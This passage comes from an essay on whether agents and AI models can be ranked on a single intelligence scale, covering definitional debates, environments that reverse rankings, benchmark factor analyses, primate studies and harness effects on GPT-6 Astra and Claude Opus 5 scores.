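The claim that minds can't be compared at all is harder to defend. If two agents attempt the same task under the same conditions, anyone can compare their results, even if the agents' own "problems" differ. Pluralism also has a drawback, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If every strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes between them. They suggest that pluralists ask instead how dangerous a system is to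 others, how efficient it is in its environment, or how innovative it is compared with other agents.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to a single scale but keep the idea of general intelligence. They define it much as Legg and Hutter do, but argue that any weighting of all the possible goals and environments is arbitrary. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another that is about as plausible might give a very different number. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which surpasses humans at some tasks and makes errors at others that few people would make. The gap between the scores of two minds with such different strengths would vary widely across environments, so a mind with a substantial average lead could still score lower in many of them.

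Yet Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Different weightings can produce the same ranking when the gap is large enough, even if no single weighting is correct. A critic of linear scales can therefore rank a person above a chess program for breadth, while declining to say whether the person or a current language model is more intelligent.

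## 2020 to 2026: realistic environments that reverse the ranking

A few contrived exceptions would not overturn the default ranking, so its critics need cases that are realistic and common. Several candidates came up in June 2021, in the comments under Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a report on the risks of advanced AI. Ngo had described intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, intending this as a more accessible version of Legg and Hutter's definition. A commenter, Linch, asked whether such a definition allows for situations in which being smarter makes an agent worse off on average.

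### Can being smarter be worse?

Ngo answered that there definitely are such environments, and gave two examples. In one, Omega, an imaginary being from decision theory that knows almost perfectly how others think and act, penalises all smart agents. In the other, an agent notices more crucial considerations as its intelligence increases, and each new one can raise or lower its success. Linch later added a world where anti-induction works, so that whatever has happened most often is the least likely to happen next. Linch also gave the example of an agent that earns trust by proving it is less intelligent.

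Linch worried mainly about Legg and Hutter's definition itself. Suppose that every environment has three levels of insight, which lead to actions worth 10, −10 and 20. The definition then ranks the middle level last, even if it comes from the same learning algorithm as the first level with more computing power. Ngo saw two ways this could happen. Someone might have defined the set of environments in a "very gerrymandered way", which a wider set would fix. Or the extra computing power might have landed the agent in "a valley of bad thinking", in which case he was willing to say that it had made the agent less intelligent.

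Linch replied that this makes intelligence beneficial by definition, and preferred to treat its benefit as a hypothesis to test in environments that might naturally arise. Ngo liked the example about trust. He agreed that a behavioural definition, which looks only at results, might differ in important ways from a cognitive one based on processes such as planning and abstraction. He thought a cognitive definition would be more useful even if both ranked all agents identically, whereas Linch was mainly interested in cases where the rankings differ. Both concluded that the disagreement was probably unimportant. Ngo had no cognitive definition to offer, and said in his 2022 interview with Filan that people don't understand what general intelligence really is.

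Whether the examples change the ranking by intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined. Under a cognitive definition, if a less capable agent does better in some environment, only the ranking by success reverses. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the ranking by intelligence changes too, but only if environments of that kind have enough weight in the average.

Linch considered Omega and anti-induction contrived, and so a small part of what agents realistically face. They resemble the environments constructed in earlier proofs to reward one agent's choices and punish another's. No animal could live in a thoroughly anti-inductive world, where the food that had nourished it so far would be the most likely to poison it next.

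Investing gives a more ordinary example of the levels of insight. A novice might leave savings in a fund that tracks the whole market. Someone who has learned to read price charts might trade every week and lose money on fees, while an expert who knows how little the charts predict might go back to the fund. With Linch's numbers, an agent that moves past the first level gains on average only if its chance of reaching the third is above two-thirds, because 20p − 10(1 − p) exceeds 10 only when p is above 2/3. The chart reader knows more than the novice but earns less, so their ranking by success reverses. Whether their ranking by intelligence also reverses depends on whether the same habit of thought helps in other environments.

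### Thinking that costs time or money

A better decision may arrive too late to be useful. Suppose a fast agent decides in 0.2 seconds and is right 70% of the time, while a careful one takes 0.8 seconds and is right 90% of the time. If the value of a right decision falls steadily from 1 to 0 over T seconds, the fast agent scores 0.7(1 − 0.2/T) on average and the careful one 0.9(1 − 0.8/T). The careful agent scores higher only when T is more than 2.9 seconds.

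*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this trade-off with Qwen2.5 language models of different sizes. Larger models generally give better answers but take longer. In a trading simulation based on one day's prices for Nvidia and Amazon shares, each model started with $10,000, and models that responded faster got better prices. In the fighting game Street Fighter, pairs of models played 40 matches, and Kang and colleagues converted the results into ratings. The table shows the models at 8-bit numerical precision and gives their sizes in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A dash means that no version of the model is among the six leading results for that task.

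| Parameters | Response time (milliseconds) | Trading return for the day | Street Fighter rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 801 | 23.1% | – |
| 7 billion | 394 | −12.9% | −0.44 |
| 3 billion | 222 | – | 2.19 |
| 1.5 billion | 142 | – | −1.25 |

The largest model led in trading, while the 3-billion-parameter model led in the game. The smallest model was the fastest but had the lowest rating shown, so speed alone wasn't enough. The game also accepts only about five actions per second, so responding in under 200 milliseconds brings no benefit. Kang and colleagues added tailored examples to the game's instructions to help models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, which may explain part of the 3-billion-parameter model's success.

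The ranking reverses between two realistic tasks, but this is mainly a reversal of success rather than intelligence. Legg and Hutter's model doesn't count response time, and the larger models might win if the game waited for them. Someone choosing a system to play the game as it is should still choose the 3-billion model. Success was an even poorer guide to intelligence when Kang and colleagues compressed the 14-billion model so heavily that it stopped working. Few people would call the broken model more intelligent than working versions of the 7-billion model, but it ended the trading day with a return of 0%, while they lost between 3% and 13%.

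Computation also costs money. In *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* by Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), AI agents entered programming contests with 12 problems, worth up to 54 points in total. Each agent had a fixed budget of credits, which it spent on generating text, running tests and buying hints. Gemini-2.5-pro came first and GPT-5-Codex second in all four contests, over five runs of each. Gemini attempted many problems and made more mistakes, while Codex attempted only those it was confident about. Codex sometimes scored as high as 29, although the leading agents usually scored around 15. Zhou and colleagues concluded that Gemini was "a more effective competitor, not necessarily a superior problem-solver".

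A few very good runs are weak evidence that Codex was the better problem-solver, because some may have been lucky. Knowing which problems to attempt is arguably also part of intelligence. The top two finished in the same order in every contest, even though the contests differed in difficulty, so a defender of default rankings could cite the same results.

More recent models also run into limits. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use computers, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash ran out of its 20 steps in 41% of rounds. Kimi K3 was fairly accurate in the work it delivered, but it wrote no files in 128 rounds, so 437 checks had nothing to assess. Under the same limits, raising the amount of reasoning improved Claude Sonnet 5's results by 7 percentage points but made no significant difference to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 already used about four times as many reasoning tokens (fragments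 of text) per task as Claude Opus 5, but passed slightly fewer tasks.

### Partners and rivals who respond to ability

In Linch's example about trust, a more capable agent can end up with less because of how other agents respond to it. Suppose an investor can give a recipient $10, which the recipient turns into $30. If the recipient is a simple program that always returns half, the investor can confirm this by reading its code, so the investor hands over the money and each side ends up with $15. A more capable agent could also return half, but it could find a way to keep everything. If the investor can't rule this out and keeps the $10, the capable agent gets nothing.

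The investor needs to know how the recipient works inside. Legg and Hutter's environments respond only to an agent's actions, so rewards can't depend on its code or on its intelligence as such. In their model, a capable agent that always acts like the simple program gets the same rewards. If the investor knows in advance which of the two has arrived and treats them differently, the agents are no longer in the same environment. Omega also has to respond to something other than actions to punish smart agents for being smart.

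In practice, people often know whom they are dealing with, so the simple program's advantage can be real. The program is more successful, but it doesn't reason any better. The capable agent can also gain the same advantage by letting the simple program decide for it, much as people use contracts and escrow accounts to limit what they can do later. Linch noted that an agent able to lie convincingly about being simple would be smarter by either definition.

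Rivals can respond to ability without looking inside anyone. Consider a three-way duel, a standard puzzle in game theory. In each round, all the players still in the game shoot at the same time, and each aims at the more accurate of its opponents, or picks one at random if they are equally accurate. The game continues until at most one player is left. Two places belong to players who hit 70% and 50% of the time, and the third is open to a newcomer:

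| Newcomer's accuracy | Wins alone against the 70% player | Wins alone against the 50% player | Wins the three-way duel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 47% | 6% |
| 50% | 18% | 33% | 38% |

The more accurate newcomer does better against either opponent alone, but much worse against both together, because both aim at it first. Accuracy stands in for any visible ability that makes an agent dangerous, such as skill at a strategy game. The opponents need only a record of past hits to choose their target, so this reversal can happen within Legg and Hutter's model. An accurate shooter could avoid the reversal by missing on purpose in earlier games, so a planner that understood the situation might still do better than a less accurate one. The reversal applies to agents that show their ability when they would do better to hide it.

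### Crowding

In other environments, an agent does badly because too many others reason the same way. *Intelligent systems in the context of surrounding environment* (Wakeling and Bak, 2001) studied this with the minority game, in which agents repeatedly choose one of two groups and those in the smaller group win. A small neural network controlled each of the 251 agents, with 48 neurons in its middle layer in most experiments. An agent with a memory of 3 sees which group won in each of the last three rounds. After losing, an agent weakens the connections that led to its choice, and after winning it changes nothing.

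| Population | Result |
|---|---|
| 251 agents with memories of 1 to 8, in equal numbers | Success rises with memory and then levels off, but no agent wins half the time |
| One agent with a memory of 3 and 250 with a memory of 2 | The single agent wins about 99.8% of the time |
| One agent with a memory of 8 and 250 with a memory of 4 | The single agent does no better than tossing a coin |

Wakeling and Bak explain the poor results of the mixed population with a short calculation. Suppose all agents have the same memory and a particular history of results comes up again. Those who won last time repeat their choice, and those who lost choose at random, so about half of the losers stay where they were. These now form the smaller group. If a share x won last time, the share that wins this time is therefore

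(1 − x)/2

The share of winners starts at 1/2, goes to 1/4, 3/8 and 5/16, and settles at 1/3. An agent that tossed a coin would win about half the time.

The calculation also shows why one extra round of memory can be so valuable. Each time a given history comes up, the side that won last time loses. With a memory of 2 there are four possible histories, each followed by two alternating outcomes, so the results settle into a repeating cycle of eight rounds. Any three consecutive results identify the current position in the cycle, so an agent with a memory of 3 can learn what comes next. Anti-induction is correct here for each history, though it seemed contrived as a rule for a whole world. It is correct only because the other agents all learn from the past in the same way.

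The agent with a memory of 8 faced 256 possible histories but had too few neurons to use them. In further games, Wakeling and Bak put one agent with a memory of 5 among 250 with a memory of 4, and that agent did better when the networks had more neurons. The extra memory helped only with enough processing power to use it.

These results reverse the ranking of learners and coin-tossers, but not the ranking of learners by memory, because longer memory was an advantage up to a point among the learning agents in the mixed population. An agent with a memory of 3 easily beats a coin-tosser when everyone else has a memory of 2. If everyone else also has a memory of 3, the calculation gives the agent about a one-third chance of winning, and the coin-tosser does better. The agent's mind is the same in both cases, and a cognitive definition would rank it above the coin-tosser in both, but which one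 wins depends on the number of similar agents.

This result depends on how the agents learn. Wakeling and Bak contrast their results with earlier simulations by Metzler, Kinzel and Kanter, in which a population of identical networks of a different type settled at a 50% success rate. A single agent with more memory also does worse when the other agents have varied memories, because their behaviour is harder to predict.

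### When more sophisticated groups do worse

In two studies from 2026, language models that share a limited resource play a similar game. In each round, an agent either requests one unit or holds back. If the requests don't exceed the capacity, each agent that made a request scores a point and the others lose one. If they do, the system overloads and the agents that held back score instead.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of four language models share a system with a capacity of two units. Groups of larger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for groups of smaller models. Four agents deciding by coin toss would overload it in 31.25% of rounds. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs also differed in the models' assigned personalities and in how randomness was added, so size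 may not explain the whole gap. Personality had a large effect in groups of three sharing a capacity of one unit, where groups instructed to be cautious overloaded the system in 25% of rounds and groups instructed to be optimistic did so in 89%.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, compared five kinds of population, each with seven agents. The simplest agents make requests at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. The others use small language models to forecast demand. These models are identical in some populations and varied in others, and in some they adapt to their results. In the most sophisticated population, the agents also form groups, which Johnson calls tribes. He tested capacities from one to six units and ran each population that required simulation 20 times, with 500 rounds per run.

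When capacity was below about half the number of agents, the random agents caused the fewest overloads. With one unit of capacity, the population with tribes overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds, while the binomial formula gives about 26% for the random agents. The order reversed when capacity was plentiful. With six units, the random agents would overload the system about 34% of the time, while the two most sophisticated populations almost never did. Johnson found the same reversal with 11 and 15 agents when capacity was near half the number of agents. He concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should run identical, cheap software in all the cars, but that with five stations it should invest in varied, adaptive models.

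The comparison favours the random agents in one respect, because Johnson set their probability to match the capacity. The language models aren't given the capacity, although the program running the experiment uses it to convert their forecasts into probabilities. Overloads also measure only part of a group's performance, since a group that never requested anything would have none. In the population with tribes, average demand stayed around three or four even when more units were available, so some capacity went unused.

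Johnson never put simple and sophisticated agents in the same population. Each comparison changes the whole population, so it can't show which kind of agent would do better among the same companions. His results are evidence about which population to deploy, but they don't show that a sophisticated individual ranks below a simple one.

Individual agents can score well even when the group does badly. In the population with tribes and one unit of capacity, the agents that followed their models' forecasts won 84.2% of the time. Under Johnson's rules, an agent that forecasts high demand and trusts the forecast will usually hold back, while one that bets against the forecast will usually make a request. If three agents make requests and four hold back, the system overloads and the four that held back score. Most of the winners' points therefore probably came from leaving the resource alone, so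 an agent could score well without getting to charge a car.

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) varied the agents' ability and their rules for sharing information separately. More capable agents did not always make a more capable group. Better rules helped when the group had trouble putting its information into a form all its members could use, but they lost their advantage when stronger agents could do this themselves. Whether greater ability solves a group's problem therefore depends on the cause.

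### Intelligence as a property of an agent in its context

Some philosophers conclude from such cases that intelligence belongs to a system that includes the agent, not to the agent itself. In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully and attribute it to an "agent-in-context", a system made up of an agent and whatever its performance depends on, including other agents, language and technology.

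Barack and Jaegle explain the idea with a battery, a wire and a socket. When the three are connected correctly, a bulb screwed into the socket lights up. No one or two of these parts can light it alone, so the disposition to light bulbs belongs to the whole system. They argue that an agent likewise won't generally maintain its performance when its context changes. They infer that intelligence is tied to a context, is specific to particular tasks, and can't be compared across agents on a single scale. Wakeling and Bak had reached a similar view. On their account, a bacterium that swims towards sugar, or tumbles in a random direction when it senses none, responds intelligently to the problem of finding food.

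The example still allows comparisons. Someone can replace the battery, keep the same wire and socket, and see which battery makes the bulb brighter. Barack and Jaegle accept that each part contributes its own dispositions, such as the battery's disposition to produce a current, and an agent could contribute its ability to learn or plan in the same way. A stronger battery makes most bulbs brighter, though it burns out a bulb designed for a weaker one. Batteries could therefore have a default ranking, even though no battery can light a bulb alone. To rule out a default ranking of minds, Barack and Jaegle would have to show not only that performance depends on context, but also that changing the context often reverses the order of two agents.

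*Defining dangerous AI* (2025) compares agents within a class of environments. It argues that the usual concept of AGI overlooks how other agents can affect an AI's capabilities and behavior. It instead proposes "power-intelligence", an agent's capacity to influence a class of similar environments that contain many agents. Under its definition, an AI is dangerous if it has high power-intelligence and relationships that might give it a reason to harm others. The paper examines relationships including competition, dependence and complementarity.

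An agent can have considerable influence and still score badly. In Johnson's game, three agents that keep making requests can overload a system with one unit of capacity. They decide the result for everyone but lose a point each time. Power-intelligence would therefore rank some agents differently from Legg and Hutter's measure, which counts only rewards. Like Goertzel's proposed definition, power-intelligence ranks agents only within a chosen class of environments.

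### Whether a wider set of environments removes the problem

Ngo's suggestion of using a wider set of environments works well against Omega. For every imaginary being that punishes intelligence, there is another that rewards it, and there is no reason to include only one of them unless the set is deliberately slanted. Ordinary reversals don't cancel out as neatly, because deadlines, suspicious partners and crowds have recurring causes. A wider set would still include many situations that favour capable agents, such as problems with generous time limits and employers who pay for visible ability.

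Suppose a capable agent leads by 5 points in most environments but trails by 20 where rivals unite against it. It has the higher average score as long as those environments make up less than 20% of the total. At 15%, its average lead is 1.25 points. It still loses in that 15%, so averaging over a wider set of environments can preserve its rank but doesn't remove the reversals.

Deciding how many such environments to include is especially hard when they contain other agents. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) point out that a test's difficulty then depends on the opponents' intelligence, and intelligence is what the test is supposed to measure. If testers pick opponents at random, they can compare two agents on the chosen tasks but can't construct a universal scale.

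Insa-Cabrera and colleagues describe a possible solution, the Darwin-Wallace distribution. It starts with agents drawn at random, with simpler programs more likely to be chosen. The agents interact in random environments, and agents that earn low rewards risk being replaced, so later generations should contain more capable opponents. The researchers acknowledge that the process appears impossible to compute in practice. It also needs one reference machine for the environments and another for the agents, which brings back the arbitrary choice that affected universal intelligence. If selection fills the population with similar agents, it could also make crowding more common.

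Crowding also causes a problem that no fixed set of environments can solve, because people who act on a ranking change the environments that agents face. In Wakeling and Bak's game, a lone agent with a memory of 3 wins almost every round against agents with a memory of 2. If all 251 players notice this and switch to a memory of 3, each wins only about a third of the time, and the next player to join would do better by tossing a coin. Adding mazes and arithmetic problems to the set might keep the learner ranked above the coin-tosser on average, but it wouldn't help anyone choose an agent for that game.

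## How often rankings reverse in tests of animals and AI systems

Deadlines, rivals and crowds can put a less capable agent ahead of a more capable one. Researchers can count how often this happens by giving many subjects the same tasks. Psychologists have compared people this way for more than a century, and researchers have since compared primates, simple programs and language models.

### The positive manifold

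In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, meaning that scores on every pair of tests in a set are positively correlated. To summarise it, they look for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that would account for most of the variation in scores. Spearman proposed a single factor, g, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component in such an analysis typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human scores.

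Two tests can be positively correlated and still rank many pairs of people in opposite orders. If the scores are jointly normal with correlation r, the chance of this happening for a randomly chosen pair is arccos(r)/π, with the angle in radians.

| Correlation between two tests | Pairs of people who change places |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5% |
| 0.90 | 14% |
| 0.75 | 23% |
| 0.50 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 42% |
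| 0 | 50% |

If many tests are all equally correlated and their first component accounts for half the variation, the correlation between any two tests is about 0.5. About a third of all pairs of people then swap ranks from one test to the next. That is the average over random pairs, and the chance for a given pair, Φ(−d/s), falls as the gap in ability, d, grows.

The positive manifold doesn't prove that people have a single general ability either. Krakauer mentions an alternative from Thomson in 1916, in which each test draws on a sample of many smaller abilities. Suppose there are 100 unrelated abilities and each test uses 50 of them at random. Two tests then share about 25, so their scores have a correlation of about 0.5 even though no general ability exists. A person's rank on these tests would not predict their rank on a new test that used none of the 100 abilities.

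### Primates across tasks

*Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others* (Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson, 2006) looks for consistent rankings among primates. It collects results for 24 genera, or groups of closely related species, on nine kinds of task with 30 testing procedures in total. In one kind, the animal sees several crossed strings, one of them tied to food, and may pull only one. In another, it has to move food along a bent wire. Most primates rely on sight and use their hands well, so the same apparatus suits nearly all of them. Comparing primates therefore comes fairly close to comparing minds that have the same senses and muscles.

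Deaner and colleagues pooled results only from nearly identical procedures. They left out infants, animals raised in isolation, and animals that earlier researchers had picked for unusually good or poor ability. They then used a statistical model to test whether some genera did better overall or only on particular kinds of task. The genera differed significantly in overall performance, and no genus did especially well on particular kinds of task. Great apes outperformed the other groups. The order was consistent in about 85% of 229 comparisons between two genera.

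Individual procedures still produced large reversals. In one string procedure, gorillas ranked fourth of ten genera and baboons ranked last. In one memory procedure, in which the animal sees food disappear and has to wait before choosing where to look for it, baboons ranked second of twelve and gorillas tied for eighth. Orang-utans came first in both. Most of the studies tested few animals, so chance may explain some of these results.

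The choice of tasks also affects the number of reversals found. Deaner and colleagues used only kinds of task on which earlier studies had found differences between species, and none of the tasks was social. They therefore could not find reversals caused by suspicious partners, rivals or crowds.

Despite their findings, Deaner and colleagues call the idea of ranking animals on a one-dimensional scale of intelligence "flawed". They claim only that one genus can be better than another at a wide variety of problems while lacking some of the other's special abilities. Clark's nutcracker, the bird that remembers thousands of seed stores, has such an ability, which a comparison limited to primates can't include. Rankings that include humans may reverse too. In one well-known experiment, a young chimpanzee outscored university students at recalling where numerals had flashed on a screen. Critics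 replied that the chimpanzee had practised far more, and the interpretation remains disputed.

### Early tests of programs

Comparing people with programs requires a test that suits both. In *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) gave a prototype of such a test to humans and to Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns from rewards how much each action is worth in each situation. The prototype came from ANYNT, a project to measure humans, animals and machines on one scale. Like the universal intelligence measure, it used environments generated from computational principles instead of hand-picked games or puzzles.

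He judged the test partly by whether the gap between the scores of humans and Q-learning matched the difference in intelligence people expected. This is a reasonable way to find faults in a new test, but it assumes that humans rank above Q-learning, so a test that passes isn't independent evidence for that ranking. If the two had scored equally, a defender of the default could have blamed the test, while a critic could have said it showed a class of environments in which the human advantage disappears.

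Hernández-Orallo, who supervised that thesis, later asked whether a positive manifold would appear among artificial agents that nobody had designed to be good at anything. In *Is Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns (SLODR) Meaningful for Artificial Agents?* (2016), he built each task from a ring of 21 cells containing 0s and 1s. The cells change at every step according to a fixed rule, and each of the 256 possible rules defines one task. The agent occupies a cell, sees the two neighbouring cells, and can move or change the contents of its own cell. It earns more reward when there are more 1s nearby.

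Hernández-Orallo generated 400 agents as random programs of up to 20 instructions. Of the 32,640 pairs of tasks, 91% had positively correlated scores, though the average correlation was only 0.146. He attributed the positive correlations to the tasks' shared goal, because an agent that tends to surround itself with 1s does fairly well under many rules. In a second experiment with 256 agents, he rewarded 0s instead of 1s half of the time and let the agents' programs read their rewards. The average correlation fell to 0.004. By the formula above, the chance that two agents change places between tasks rose from about 45% to almost exactly 50%. The positive correlations in the first experiment therefore depended mostly on what the tasks rewarded, and the default ranking of these agents disappeared when the goals varied.

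The experiment also addressed Spearman's finding that the average correlation between tests was 0.78 in a group of people with low ability but only 0.47 in a group with normal ability. At those correlations, about 22% of pairs of people in the first group would change places between two tests, compared with 34% in the second. If the same held for AI, rankings would become less stable as systems improved. The psychologist Arthur Jensen suggested that the correlations were lower in abler groups because those groups varied less.

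When Hernández-Orallo gave more capable agents harder tasks, he found the opposite trend, with slightly higher correlations among the more capable agents. He conjectured that the positive manifold would grow stronger as agents became more intelligent and diverse. The correlations in this experiment were all close to zero, so they provide little support for a general law. Language models, a more recent population, show much higher correlations.

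### One factor in AI benchmark scores

A benchmark is a standard set of scored tasks, and developers usually report results on many benchmarks. Krakauer analysed 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. For the 19 models with scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, one component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. He also cites Ilić and Gignac's earlier analysis, which found about 66% across 591 models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the figure at about half, using a much more varied set of benchmarks. Each percentage depends on the models and tests in the sample, so they aren't estimates of one fixed quantity.

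Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this pattern to put models on a single scale. Its Epoch AI Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks and estimates their relative difficulty from models tested on more than one. Models score higher if they do better on harder benchmarks.

In a separate analysis of pairs of benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Under the normal assumption, about 20% of pairs of models would change places between two typical benchmarks in the same category, and about 25% between benchmarks in different categories, a difference of only about five percentage points. On this evidence, a defender of the default can say that the order of two models on one test predicts their order on another about three times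 out of four.

Some pairs of tests correlate much less. Krakauer found a correlation of 0.04 between a programming benchmark and a difficult general-knowledge benchmark, which would make one ranking almost useless for predicting the other. Few models had scores on both, so the figure is very uncertain.

After removing the general component, Epoch AI found a second one that separated models good at operating software and completing office tasks from models good at vision and very hard mathematics. The models at the office-task end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and those at the other end were all made by OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". It was only borderline significant, but it suggests that a Claude model and an OpenAI model with similar general scores are likely to reverse in rank, with the Claude model ahead on office tasks and the OpenAI model ahead on mathematics.

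A much larger sample gave similar results. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for the scores of more than 4,000 open models. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1, a general factor alone predicted held-out answers with a score of 0.90, while a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark scored 0.95. They also found that when greater size improves scores on one benchmark, scores on another can fall. Many of the models were modified copies of a few originals, so the sample contains far fewer than 4,000 independent designs.

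### Close rivals and models years apart

All these correlations depend on how different the models in the sample are. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that cover a long period. One benchmark it cites has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Another includes only models released since December 2024, and its rankings are more likely to differ from those on other tests.

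A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a score is the sum of general ability and an unrelated part specific to the test, and two tests correlate at 0.75 across all models. About 23% of pairs of models then rank in opposite order on the two tests. If the tests and models stay the same but we compare only a group whose general ability varies half as much, the correlation falls to 0.43 and the share of reversals rises to 36%. Halving the spread again lowers the correlation to 0.16 and raises the share of reversals to 45%.

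Krakauer's results by release period show such a fall. He used two benchmarks in mathematics, one in programming and one in general knowledge.

| Release period | Models | Mean correlation | Variation in first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

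By the formula for reversals, a fall in correlation from 0.90 to 0.43 would raise the share of pairs that change places from 14% to 36%. Krakauer links the fall to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He suggests that these models excel at tests that need a deep search for a solution, while larger conventional models excel at tests that need broad recall. That would contradict Hernández-Orallo's conjecture. However, the last group has only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. A narrower spread of ability could also explain the whole drop.

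Rankings can also reverse when a benchmark has become too easy. When every leading model scores above 90%, the remaining differences are small, and a few ambiguous questions can determine the order. A reversal on such a test gives little information about the models.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a large table of results for recent models that allows a direct count of reversals between pairs. The figures below leave out safety tests and two indexes that combine other tests. The comparison of the two Claude models also leaves out ExploitGym, a hacking test, because Claude Fable 5's score there came from a version with fewer safeguards.

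| Pair | Tests with both scores | First model ahead | Second model ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 9 | 6 |

Astra dominates its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, over this set of tests, even though the two were released close together. But models in the same family don't always rank this consistently. Claude Opus 5 leads Claude Fable 5 by 15 percentage points on a test of computer-aided design and trails it by 15 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Opus 5 wins more often overall, but Fable 5 scores higher on six of the fifteen tests.

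Astra's usual lead over Opus 5 reverses on two of their 20 shared tests. One is a coding test that Opus 5 wins by 0.1 points, too small a margin to mean much. The other is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, which the models answered with access to tools. One of Astra's largest wins is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
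|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, as OpenAI reports it | 99.9% | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, same test software and effort setting | 54.8% | 30.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 63.6% |

The first row exaggerates Astra's lead because the two models took the test with different software. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports a result for Opus 5 only at the "high" effort setting (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). It gives Astra 54.8% with the same setting and software (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The reversal remains after this correction, since Astra still leads by 25 points on the games and trails by 6 on the exam. Neither test is contrived in the way Omega is. The games require an agent to discover rules by acting, and the exam rewards knowledge and the ability to look things up.

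Two of the readings of "more intelligent than", winning the most tests and having the higher average, also rank these models differently. Astra beats Opus 5 on the separate tests by 18 to 2. But Opus 5 leads by 63.1 to 61.2 on one of the combined indexes in the same table, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which uses its own selection of tests and weights. Even with only two models, which one ranks first by majority or by average depends on which tests someone counts.

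Rankings of people and models can also reverse from one test to another. People without the relevant training score near chance on GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test, while the models in OpenAI's table score between 92% and 96%. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that the average human tester would score 48%, which was higher than Sol's best result in the company's own tests. That same tester would almost certainly have scored lower than Sol on GPQA Diamond. By September, ARC Prize had found that Astra, with OpenAI's preferred software, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A reversal that looks like a stable difference between humans and machines can therefore disappear with a newer model.

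### The software around a model

A language model takes an interactive test through a harness, the software that passes it observations, carries out its actions and decides what stays in its memory. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Its alternative for Astra also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize tried both at six effort settings:

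| Effort setting | Standard harness | Alternative harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra at low effort scores below Opus 5 at high effort with the standard harness, but effort hardly affects scores with the alternative harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol took the test with the standard harness.

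OpenAI had already tried to explain Sol's low score in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to OpenAI, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing a sixth as much output.

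OpenAI claimed on that basis that Sol beat Opus 5, as The Decoder reported. ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard approach, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. The claimed reversal is also weaker than it looks, because Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% from a different, partly private set. Sol scored higher on the public games with the official harness too.

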